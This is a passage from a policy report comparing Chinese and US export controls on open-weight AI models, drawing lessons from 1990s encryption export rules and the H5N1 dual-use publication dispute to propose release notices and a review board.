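The ministry clearly designed the registration for ordinary business deals. An exporter must give the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price, and should normally file separately for each recipient. A developer that posts weights publicly has no particular recipient or destination and charges nothing. The ministry has presumably accepted something vaguer from DeepSeek and MiniMax, but it has not published instructions. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies now mainly want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

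So far, registration does not seem to cause long delays, since MiniMax finished within a week of the announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro should also have needed registration, because Moonshot posted the weights on 4 November, after the duty began, and the model's 2.8 trillion parameters put it over one of the draft's thresholds.

### The three tests for large models

Item 266504X of the draft restricts the technology of large models. According to Token Runner, a model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

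- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (here, the same thing as weights), or
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Yuyuan Tantian gives the same figures. Chan (2026) says in the Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold. The ministries did not name any models.

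The compute test uses the same threshold as California's and New York's laws and South Korea's safety duties. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights whether a model meets it, so the ministry will depend on what developers report.

The parameter test is easy to check once a model is public, but it is a weaker measure of what the model can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only a small part of its parameters at a time, and a developer could design a model of similar ability with fewer parameters in total. A company might build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the test.

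The ranking test is meant to catch such a model by measuring performance directly. But different indexes rank models differently, and an unreleased model has no public score, so the developer would have to run the evaluations itself and estimate the model's rank. The ranking can also change within weeks, so a model in the top ten in October might be out of it by December and then need no permit under this test. That may be deliberate, because the commerce ministry's spokesperson said in a Q&A published with the announcement that the ministry would take outdated technologies off the list.

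The draft covers some models regardless of size. It would ban the export of any model that was trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and then offered as a service. Exporting a model trained on "important data", one level down, would require a permit. A small hospital model could therefore face stricter treatment than a giant general one, and developers would have to know whether their training data includes either category.

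The draft also covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Advanced agents would need an export permit if they can split a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. Exporting agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure would be banned. The ban would also cover technology for using AI to write and mutate malicious code, while AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws would need a permit. It is less clear how these last two rules apply to general models that are good at hacking, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rules are probably aimed at purpose-built tools, because covering every such model would make the three size and ranking tests largely redundant.

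### Publishing, hosting and installing a model abroad

For a model on the restricted list, the spokesperson said that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China. They therefore cover installing the model on a customer's servers abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports, but not selling access to it through an API, an app or a website. A Chinese company can get an automatic permit if it installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where it keeps more control.

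Under the Chinese draft, publishing as open source also gets an automatic permit, which the spokesperson said would in practice mean approval as soon as the exporter reports the export. Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is outside the controls. The controls still cover a new release, as Token Runner points out, because the technology is not public until the developer posts it. American and Chinese officials start from much the same idea, that there is no use in controlling what everybody already has, but the US regulations exempt technology from the moment of posting and the Chinese draft exempts it just afterwards.

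The automatic permit makes a large practical difference. Under China's general regulations on technology exports, a company normally has to obtain a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days, before it may negotiate seriously with a foreign buyer. After signing a contract, it applies for the permit, which can take another 15 working days. Publishing a model involves no buyer or contract, so nobody could do it through this process.

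How much the automatic permit restricts publication will depend on how officials use it. The spokesperson did not mention any safety test for open releases. Yuyuan Tantian argues that governments can check models themselves, because testing a model costs far less than training one, but the published procedure relies on exporters to assess their own models. Under the procedure as described, the ministry would learn which models are about to be released and could object.

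The Chinese government might want the chance to refuse a model before its release. In July, Reuters reported that officials had met with AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE. In August, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control, although it could certainly stop a Chinese company from releasing weights. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the government already watches its domestic internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seemed a more likely reason. The October draft fits this view fairly well. It favours open releases, and its bans mostly cover hacking tools and sensitive data or uses, but it also creates a step at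 which officials could refuse a model that alarmed them.

### The same model in Seattle and in Beijing

Suppose a company in Seattle and a company in Beijing each use 4×10^25 FLOP to train identical text models with 2.4 trillion weights. Both want to post their models on the American download site under a licence that allows any use and any sharing.

The Seattle company checks that the model is not designed for weapons, that anyone can download it, that the licence allows sharing and that no exception applies. It can then publish without asking anyone for permission. The 2025 rule would also have allowed this, because the model's 4×10^25 training operations are less than half the 10^26 threshold and the weights would be public.

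Under the draft list, the Beijing company's model is restricted because its 2.4 trillion weights exceed the second threshold, although its training compute is below the first. One match is enough, so the company can skip the ranking test. It still has to make sure that it used no core data, since a ban on exporting the model would take precedence over the automatic permit for open source. Today it must register before it uploads the weights. If the draft becomes final as written, it will need the automatic permit instead.

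If the Beijing company had built the model with 1.9 trillion weights and the same training compute, only the ranking test would remain. The company would need a permit to publish only if the model ranked in the top ten.

| What the company does | Seattle company, under US rules | Beijing company, under the Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | No permit | Automatic permit first (registration until the draft is final) |
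| Sends unpublished weights to a customer abroad | An export, which needs a permit if the customer or country is restricted | An export, which needs an ordinary permit |
| Lets foreigners use the model on its servers | Disputed since June 2026 | No permit |
| Shares weights that are already public | No permit | No permit |

As the table shows, an American company may face more legal doubt when it keeps its model on its own servers than when it publishes it, while a Chinese company can sell access to the same model with no export formalities but has to file before publishing it. For example, if a hospital in Lisbon wants the Beijing model on its own machines, the company needs an ordinary permit to install it before publication. Once the weights are public, the hospital can download them itself.

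The Beijing company also has to follow both countries' export controls, because it is uploading to an American site. It can satisfy both by clearing the Chinese step first. Once the weights are on the site, the exclusion for published material takes them out of the American controls too.

The order matters because the Chinese registration requirement has little force after publication. The authorities could punish the company for publishing without registering, but the weights would then be public, and the draft exempts technology already made public through open source from the controls. The ministry might argue that the exemption does not cover unauthorised releases, but people outside China who had downloaded the model would have little reason to care.

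## What encryption export controls teach about notice and permission

The published exclusion, which lets the Seattle company post its weights without asking anyone, did not always cover every kind of software. For much of the 1990s, the US government treated posting an encryption program on a public website as an export that needed a permit, much as the Chinese draft now treats the weights of a very large model. In January 2000 it began to accept an emailed notice instead of a permit, and since 2021 it has seldom required even the notice.

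### Why the permits failed

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies did not want foreign governments and terrorists to have strong encryption, so the State Department classed it as a munition. Sending it abroad required an arms export license.

Despite the controls, copies of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, reached other countries over the internet soon after the programmer Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The controls did not cover printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the working program from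 it.

Programmers outside the United States also wrote their own encryption. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. This foreign availability, as export lawyers call it, weakened the case for the controls, which cost American companies sales without stopping people abroad from getting encryption.

The government relaxed the rules in stages. The main measure was key length, counted in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

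- **1996:** President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys, up from the usual 40, if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.
- **1998:** The Commerce Department dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had just built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.
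- **2000:** Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and anyone could post encryption source code publicly after sending a notice.

### What the courts decided about code as speech

Three people sued over the permits during these years, arguing that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protected their code. The rules changed before any of the three cases was finally decided.

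Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting a cryptography textbook and, later, a disk containing source code printed in it. He was free to send the book but needed a permit for the disk. In 1996 a federal court in Washington assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech but upheld the control because the government was concerned with what the code did, not with the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without deciding the speech question.

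Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department required a permit for the source code, the paper explaining the mathematics and a set of instructions in English. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three appeal judges found the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas precisely enough for others to test. The government argued that code can also run a computer without informing anybody, but the two judges said this practical use did not remove the code's constitutional protection.

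The judges did not rule out every permit scheme. The Supreme Court had set three conditions for requiring permission to speak in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case: a short, fixed deadline, prompt review by a court, and a duty on the censor to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules met none of them. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no limit applied if they referred an application to the President, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court.

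Less than five months after ruling for Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but a judge ruled in 2003 that he had no standing to sue.

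Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter but required a permit for an electronic version containing the controlled code. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what code does if it shows that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". National security can outweigh free speech under this test. The judges never applied the test to the encryption rules. The government had changed those rules in January 2000, so the judges sent the case back to the lower court.

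Only the Sixth Circuit's ruling in Junger's case survived as an appeals court precedent. It treated source code as speech but left room for controls, so the common summary "code is speech" leaves out most of what happened in these cases. The lawsuits were probably only one cause of the reform. The government had started relaxing the rules in 1996, before any appeals court had ruled for a programmer, and foreign competition gave it a reason to continue. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the Bernstein decision would force Washington to rethink its policy if it stood, but called that a huge "if". The threat of losing in court may better explain the generous treatment of public source code in 2000 than the reform as a whole.

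### The notice that replaced the permit

The notice is now in section 742.15(b) of the export regulations. The Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* describes how an open-source project files one:

1. The project makes its encryption source code public.
2. It emails two addresses, one at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other at the National Security Agency (NSA).
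3. The email contains either a link to the code or a copy of it. Most projects send the link.
4. A project that sent a link writes again only if the link changes. A project that sent a copy has to send a new one whenever it changes the encryption functions.

As soon as the project has published the code and sent the email, the code and the program compiled from it are outside the export controls. The agencies learn where the code is and can study it, but the procedure gives them no power to refuse.

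The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, sent notices for many of them and adopted some practices of its own. It posts copies publicly so that companies using the software can see that a notice was sent. It names a contact and, where there is one, the legal entity responsible. It also recommends storing proof of delivery somewhere safer than one employee's email account. A notice covers only the public project, so a company that builds a closed product from the code has to check its own export obligations.

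In March 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for software that uses only standard cryptography, to implement a decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. BIS expected this to reduce notices about public encryption software by 80%, according to the law firm Sidley's *BIS Loosens Controls on Less Sensitive, Mass Market Encryption Items*. The duty remains for non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* points out that such methods are rare in open-source projects, because publishing the code also publishes the method. The remaining duty therefore applies to very few of these projects.

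Each notice took a few minutes to write, but the government concluded that most were not worth having. The NSA mainly learned from them that another project had used a well-known method.

### A notice for model weights

A government could ask for something similar before a provider publishes weights. The encryption rule needs several changes to be useful for this.

| | Encryption notice | Possible notice for weights |
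|---|---|---|
| Which releases | All public encryption code until 2021, now only non-standard methods | Models above a compute threshold, or with a dangerous ability that no public model has |
| When | Before or at publication | Two weeks before publication |
| Contents | A link or a copy | Provider's legal name and a contact, planned download page, file fingerprint, parent model, licence, training compute, results of safety tests |
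| Recipient | BIS and the NSA | A technical agency in the provider's country, which shares it with agencies abroad |
| When to repeat | The link moves, or the copy is out of date | The provider publishes changed weights |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if any number in the weights changes. A foreign agency that has the hash can check on release day that the published files are the ones the notice covers. The provider should not send unpublished weights to a foreign agency, since that would be an ordinary export, but the home agency could ask for an early copy to test.

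Two weeks' notice would be a small burden for most providers. Moonshot gave almost that much before it posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Announcing the release date is easier than preparing the test results, which should cover the model with its safeguards removed.

Who receives the notice matters more for AI than it did for encryption. A developer in Beijing is unlikely to notify the NSA, and an American company would hesitate to notify China's security services. Both would more easily accept a technical body such as the UK's AISI. Part of the system already exists in the EU, which requires notification for models with systemic risk. The larger gap is in the United States, where the voluntary review apparently does not cover open-weight models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the review's exact coverage was still unclear in October.

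A notice would let an agency reserve computers and staff to test the model on the day of its release. The agency could warn hospitals and software companies if the provider's own results looked bad, and it would know whom to call when somebody found a fault. It could also catch a provider that had exaggerated its safety results, since anyone can rerun tests on public weights.

The notice would not let the agency stop the release, recall the model or see who downloaded it, and the agency would have to rely on the provider's own figure for training compute. An anonymous uploader would ignore the procedure. Fine-tuned copies would have different fingerprints, and requiring a notice from every modifier would flood the agency with filings, much as the old encryption rule flooded BIS. It makes more sense to require notices only from modifiers whose changes add a dangerous ability.

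Even a notice requirement can face a free-speech challenge in the United States, because it forces a company to say something. Courts used to be lenient towards laws requiring businesses to disclose facts, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, later rulings have made such laws harder to defend, starting with a 2018 Supreme Court decision about notices in pregnancy centres. The AI company xAI has sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Requiring a link, a fingerprint and a contact name would be fairly safe, but a requirement that providers describe their own model's dangers would be easier to challenge.

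### Where weights differ from encryption

Publishing encryption methods made communications safer. A good method stays secure even when an enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Experts can therefore look for mistakes in public, and users can switch to a better version. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. The US government objected that it would lose access to other people's messages.

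Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders much less to read than publishing encryption source code does. They can test the model and sometimes find out how it does something, but they can't learn this by reading the weights. The ability that worries governments may also be an ability to attack. A model that finds flaws in software helps both companies that want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them, and once the weights are published, nobody can take the model back from the criminals. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, objects that controls on models would also slow the spread of defensive tools. This is a fair point about hacking, where defenders can use the same model to repair their own systems. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a hospital can't stop a new pathogen by running the same model.

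The argument from foreign availability applies to weights about as well as it did to encryption. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge and troubleshooting ability in biological work. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Models already published by DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so if the US government had refused permission for the release, anyone who wanted this knowledge could have downloaded a Chinese model instead.

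The biggest difference between encryption and open-source AI is the number of suppliers. A single student wrote Snuffle, and people in so many countries could write encryption software that no agreement between governments would have contained it. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, and the strongest open ones currently come from China. If Washington and Beijing both required permission, they would cover nearly all of today's leading open models. Neither could do so alone, and their agreement would need updating as training became cheaper and more countries caught up.

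### Whether publishing weights is speech

The encryption cases were about source code, which people write and read. Weights are closer to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued on Lawfare in April 2024 that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, so the Bernstein reasoning does not carry over. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct. On this view, the government may restrict weights because of what they do. Courts have allowed such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld a ban on posting it.

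There are two main replies. Michel Paradis wrote on Lawfare in July 2024 that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", because developers build them out of human expression to produce more of it. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) argues that developers' choices about training data and safeguards resemble a newspaper editor's choices. It also argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. An American user could try to invoke that right against a ban on an open model from a Beijing developer, which may have no First Amendment rights of its own.

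The editorial argument seems strongest for a chatbot's tone and opinions and weakest for its ability to break into networks, which a permit scheme would target. EFF accepts that AI models raise new questions but sees the same danger of abuse as in the 1990s. It criticises the June 2026 order to Anthropic as a control without clear and fair standards. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

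Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that any scheme requiring government permission to publish weights should have First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The obvious protections to borrow are the three from the film case. An agency would publish its criteria, such as a score on a named hacking test, and would have perhaps 30 days to decide. To block a release, it would have to go to court within that time and prove that the release would be dangerous. If the agency did nothing, the provider could publish the weights. The letter to Anthropic would probably not have met these conditions.

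People who think that weights are not speech can object that this gives away too much. An agency may need months to measure a danger that it would have to prove in weeks, perhaps with secret evidence. If it misses the deadline, it cannot get the weights back, whereas a film censor who misses one can still try to stop later screenings. Opponents of controls worry instead that good procedures would help a permit scheme survive in court, and that officials would then extend it to more and more models.

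The Sixth Circuit's test would limit such a scheme further if courts applied it to weights, because the government would have to show that refusing a release would actually reduce the harm. When Amazon released Ergo, for example, anyone could already download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Ergo had a dangerous ability that Kimi lacked, the government would have struggled to justify refusing it. A permit requirement would have more effect on models clearly ahead of everything already public, and for most other releases a notice would be nearly as useful to the government.

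## What dual-use research teaches about review before publication

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but could be used to cause serious harm. A study of how a virus might become more contagious can help doctors prepare vaccines, and it can also help someone start an epidemic. Publishing such a study is like publishing a model's weights, because the author can retract the paper but cannot take the method back from people who have read it. However, a reader still needs a laboratory and practical skill to use the method, while anyone with the right hardware can run a downloaded model.

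While the US government was replacing encryption permits with notices and then dropping most of the notices, its rules on dangerous biology became stricter, mainly because of a dispute over two papers about bird flu.

### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

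US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to look at the drafts. The board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it advised them to leave out the details that could help someone misuse the work. Selected researchers would get the full versions, but nobody had a system for choosing those researchers or sending them the papers. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, later gave the lack of such a system as the reason the journal's default was to publish everything.

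In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board considered revised drafts and changed its mind, supporting publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought that Fouchier's revised paper could still help someone do harm in the near future, and doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the findings.

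By then the Dutch health minister had told parliament, on 7 March, that sending the details outside the EU required an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). EU rules control technology connected with a list of dangerous items, which included this type of virus. No European government had applied them to a scientific manuscript before, according to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017). Fouchier faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he submitted the paper without a permit. He applied under protest, and the government granted the permit on 27 April after a closed meeting with scientists and security experts.

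The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the demand anyway. The EU rules exempt basic research and information that is already public, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It found that the study went beyond known methods and had a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling on procedural grounds, because Fouchier had received the permit he asked for and so had suffered no damage. The courts therefore never settled whether he had needed the permit.

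### Two governments and a journal

Publication of Fouchier's paper depended on the American board's advice, the Dutch permit and the editors' decision. The board could only advise, but *Science* waited for its view. The Dutch government could forbid Fouchier to send the manuscript out of the EU, but it had no say over the journal, which is based in the United States.

Fouchier's paper needed a Dutch permit, unlike Kawaoka's. Kawaoka's appeared on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the European Society for Virology (2015). The same agency funded both studies and the same board reviewed them, so the permit probably explains much of the seven-week difference. If the Dutch government had refused the permit, scientists everywhere could still have read about a similar virus in Kawaoka's *Nature* paper.

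The Dutch minister's statement listed the American board's favourable advice, and the US government's acceptance of it, among the things he had considered, although no agreement required him to consider them.

The EU rule also depended on where the journal was. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, discussed this in The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. Formally, a paper in a Dutch journal should not need a permit, even though people around the world could read it within days. If the EU ever added model weights to its control list, a developer in Rotterdam who uploaded a model to a server in Paris would raise the same question.

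### Research grants as the lever

The dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic virus. The government already paid for much of the country's research, so it attached conditions to the money.

Under a March 2012 policy, a funding agency gave a proposal extra scrutiny if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and was likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The agency then weighed the risks against the benefits and reviewed the plan for reducing them. If it was not satisfied, it could refuse to fund the proposal. A 2014 policy made universities and laboratories with federal grants review such work themselves.

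In 2013 the health department set stricter conditions for the most dangerous flu experiments and moved the decision to a level above the agency that wanted to fund the work. Epstein thinks the most important condition was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. If it could not, the laboratory would be creating a danger that hardly existed before, and an accident or theft there would be the most likely way for the virus to reach people.

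A single policy issued in May 2024 replaced the earlier ones and greatly lengthened the lists of pathogens and experiments. It also dropped the condition about nature, which Epstein considers a mistake. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the same week President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. NIH ended its support for this work in countries of concern, including China, and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest. NIH had paused 40 projects by the end of 2025, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

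The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It has no list of pathogens. Any experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, and could do serious damage to society, gets no federal money. Work that only might lead to such an outcome can still get a grant, after these steps:

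1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal falls under the policy.
2. A committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to assess the risks and write a plan for avoiding them.
3. A single national board makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.
4. The funding agency decides.

The board can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is outside the policy. Researchers who make a false declaration can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy has no procedure for appealing the board's recommendation.

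Most of this is not working yet. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the reviews. The policy gives them 180 days for the guidance in one passage and 120 in another, and the 120 days ran out on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed NIH's requirements as pending. Some scientists have therefore waited more than a year for a decision.

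The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing biological models and software, unless it involves an institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will instead monitor the overlap of AI and biology. An American university therefore does not have to go to the board before publishing the weights of a model that designs proteins or viruses, but anyone who wants federal money to build a dangerous design in a laboratory does.

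### What the reviews caught and missed

Fouchier's experiments had passed the checks that existed when they began, and his laboratory had upgraded its containment for them. Van der Bruggen argues that these checks were meant to keep the virus inside the building, and that nobody had thought much about the information getting out until the results were ready. According to Epstein, the 2012 policy would have caught the proposal at the start because its lists included both the virus and the effect.

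None of the American policies covers a company that spends its own money. In 2017 it became known that a Canadian university team, paid by the American company Tonix, had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. The American grant conditions did not apply. Extending them to private work would take new regulations or a new law. The 2026 policy goes a little further, because institutions with federal life-science grants must report their privately funded work of this kind every year. Those without grants are only encouraged to follow similar rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative found the same gap in November 2026 in the new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

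The reviews have also paused work that few people consider dangerous. According to 虎嗅网, about half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the 2026 wording could prove too loose or too strict in practice. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, a 2025 review, argues that cautious regulation and public hostility deter scientists from studying how today's bird flu might evolve.

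Evidence that review prevented harm is much harder to find than evidence of its costs, because an accident that never happened leaves no record. The case for review rests mainly on how bad a pandemic would be. The costs depend a good deal on how officials define what needs review. With a list of pathogens, scientists know which work needs review, but the list can miss new dangers. A definition based on outcomes covers new dangers, but scientists have to guess how officials will interpret it.

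### When export controls obstruct safety work

Withholding a finding from publication can make it subject to export controls. An American scientist may need an export permit even to discuss unpublished research with a foreign colleague. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a paper on the horsepox case, these controls would have kept the withheld bird-flu details from health officials abroad, who were among the people the advisory board wanted to have them.

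AI companies have a similar problem when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, point out that many of the best testers are foreigners. An American employee may need a permit to show a Canadian colleague in the same office a prompt containing controlled information. The permit can take a month or more, and companies often want to finish testing within weeks, so they may use only American testers or test less. American testers face legal uncertainty too, because the rules forbid them to help design biological weapons anywhere in the world, and the government has not said clearly that a safety test does not count as such help. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation for such tests.

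The reply is that export controls also give companies a reason to test. If a chatbot gives a foreign user controlled biological information, the company may have made an illegal export, so it has reason to check beforehand what information the chatbot can provide. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this argument and note that the Commerce Department's rules already allow much sharing with citizens of 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, and that companies can get permits lasting several years. The State Department's rules on military agents are much tighter. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose an exemption for approved testers, with screened staff, stored records and audits.

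A narrow exemption seems better than dropping the controls, since a good test file may include the instructions that the controls are meant to restrict. But an open-weight provider probably has little incentive to test, because users run the model themselves and the controls don't cover published weights. Something else would have to make the provider test before release.

### A review board for model releases

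A review board could do this if it dealt with only a few models. Most providers would send only the notice described earlier, with their test results. The board would review a model if, with its safeguards removed, it gave much more help than any public model with a listed harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into networks. Like the old condition about viruses that nature could produce, this test singles out releases that add a new danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would not have needed review, because comparable Chinese models were already public. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably would have, because of its hacking ability.

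The board should publish the tests and the scores that trigger a review, so that providers do not have to guess as biologists now do. It also needs the power to call in a model that its tests do not cover, provided it does so within the two-week notice period and gives written reasons. When a provider starts a large training run, it could tell the board whether it plans to publish the weights. The board would then have months to prepare, unlike the officials who first heard of Fouchier's results after he had announced them.

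Board members would need to know biosecurity, computer security, model testing and open-source development, and none should work for the provider or its competitors. The Dutch academy of sciences wanted a permanent independent commission to advise scientists, but the government decided in October 2014 that its own export-control and biosecurity offices were enough. Van der Bruggen replied that dual use involves more than export control and that government offices are not independent. A board inside a trade ministry would face the same objection. Officials have secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, so they should be able to brief the board but not vote. Foreign experts would need the exemption for testers, or the board could not show them its most important files.

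The board could choose among three orders.

| Order | What the provider does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Waits for a fixed period while others fix the flaws that the model can find | Pauses tend to grow, as the 60 days in 2012 did |
| Staged release | Lets selected defenders and researchers use the model on its servers before publishing the weights | Helps only with harms that defenders can prepare for |
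| Withholding | Keeps the weights private, but may still offer the model as a service | Loses its purpose once someone else publishes a comparable model |

Enemark proposed something like the staged release for biology. A government would let a scientist send the full findings to a list of named recipients, and would tell the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention who the recipients were. Sending model weights to named recipients is riskier. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Giving researchers access through the provider's servers avoids this risk because they never receive the weights.

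Every order should expire, perhaps after 60 days, unless the board renews it with fresh evidence. It should end sooner if a comparable model becomes public. The American biology board's 90-day review period would be too long for models. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a model held for three months could be out of date before anyone could download it. A more realistic limit is the one suggested earlier for a permit scheme, which lets the provider publish after about 30 days.

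Fouchier lost his chance of a ruling on appeal by applying for the permit, but he risked prison if he published without one. A provider should be able to ask a court whether the review applies to its model without first submitting to the review, and the court should answer even if the board has since approved the release. If test results are disputed, a second panel could repeat the tests within two weeks.

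The grant conditions that support the biology reviews would not work here, because leading AI companies pay for their own training. A government could require review in its contracts, but companies that do not want the contracts could ignore the requirement. Binding those companies would take a law, and an American law would not bind a Beijing developer that never sought American business. China would need its own board, perhaps attached to the automatic permit in its draft export rules. The two boards could share test results, as the Dutch minister drew on the American advice. If they disagreed about two similar models, the more permissive board would in effect decide for both countries, because anyone could download the model it approved.

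## Writing licence terms that hold across borders

A licence needs no new law, whereas a review board can bind a provider only if a law gives it that power. The provider writes the licence alone and distributes the same text with the model in São Paulo, Lisbon and Luanda. Judges in those cities may disagree about how enforceable it is, and many people who reuse a model omit the licence.

### What the common licences allow

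The MIT licence, a few short paragraphs long, lets anyone use, change, share and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. Apache 2.0 adds a licence to the contributors' patents and requires people to mark the files they change. Neither limits what people do with the work. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found permissive licences like these on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Apache 2.0 alone covered 223 of the 500.

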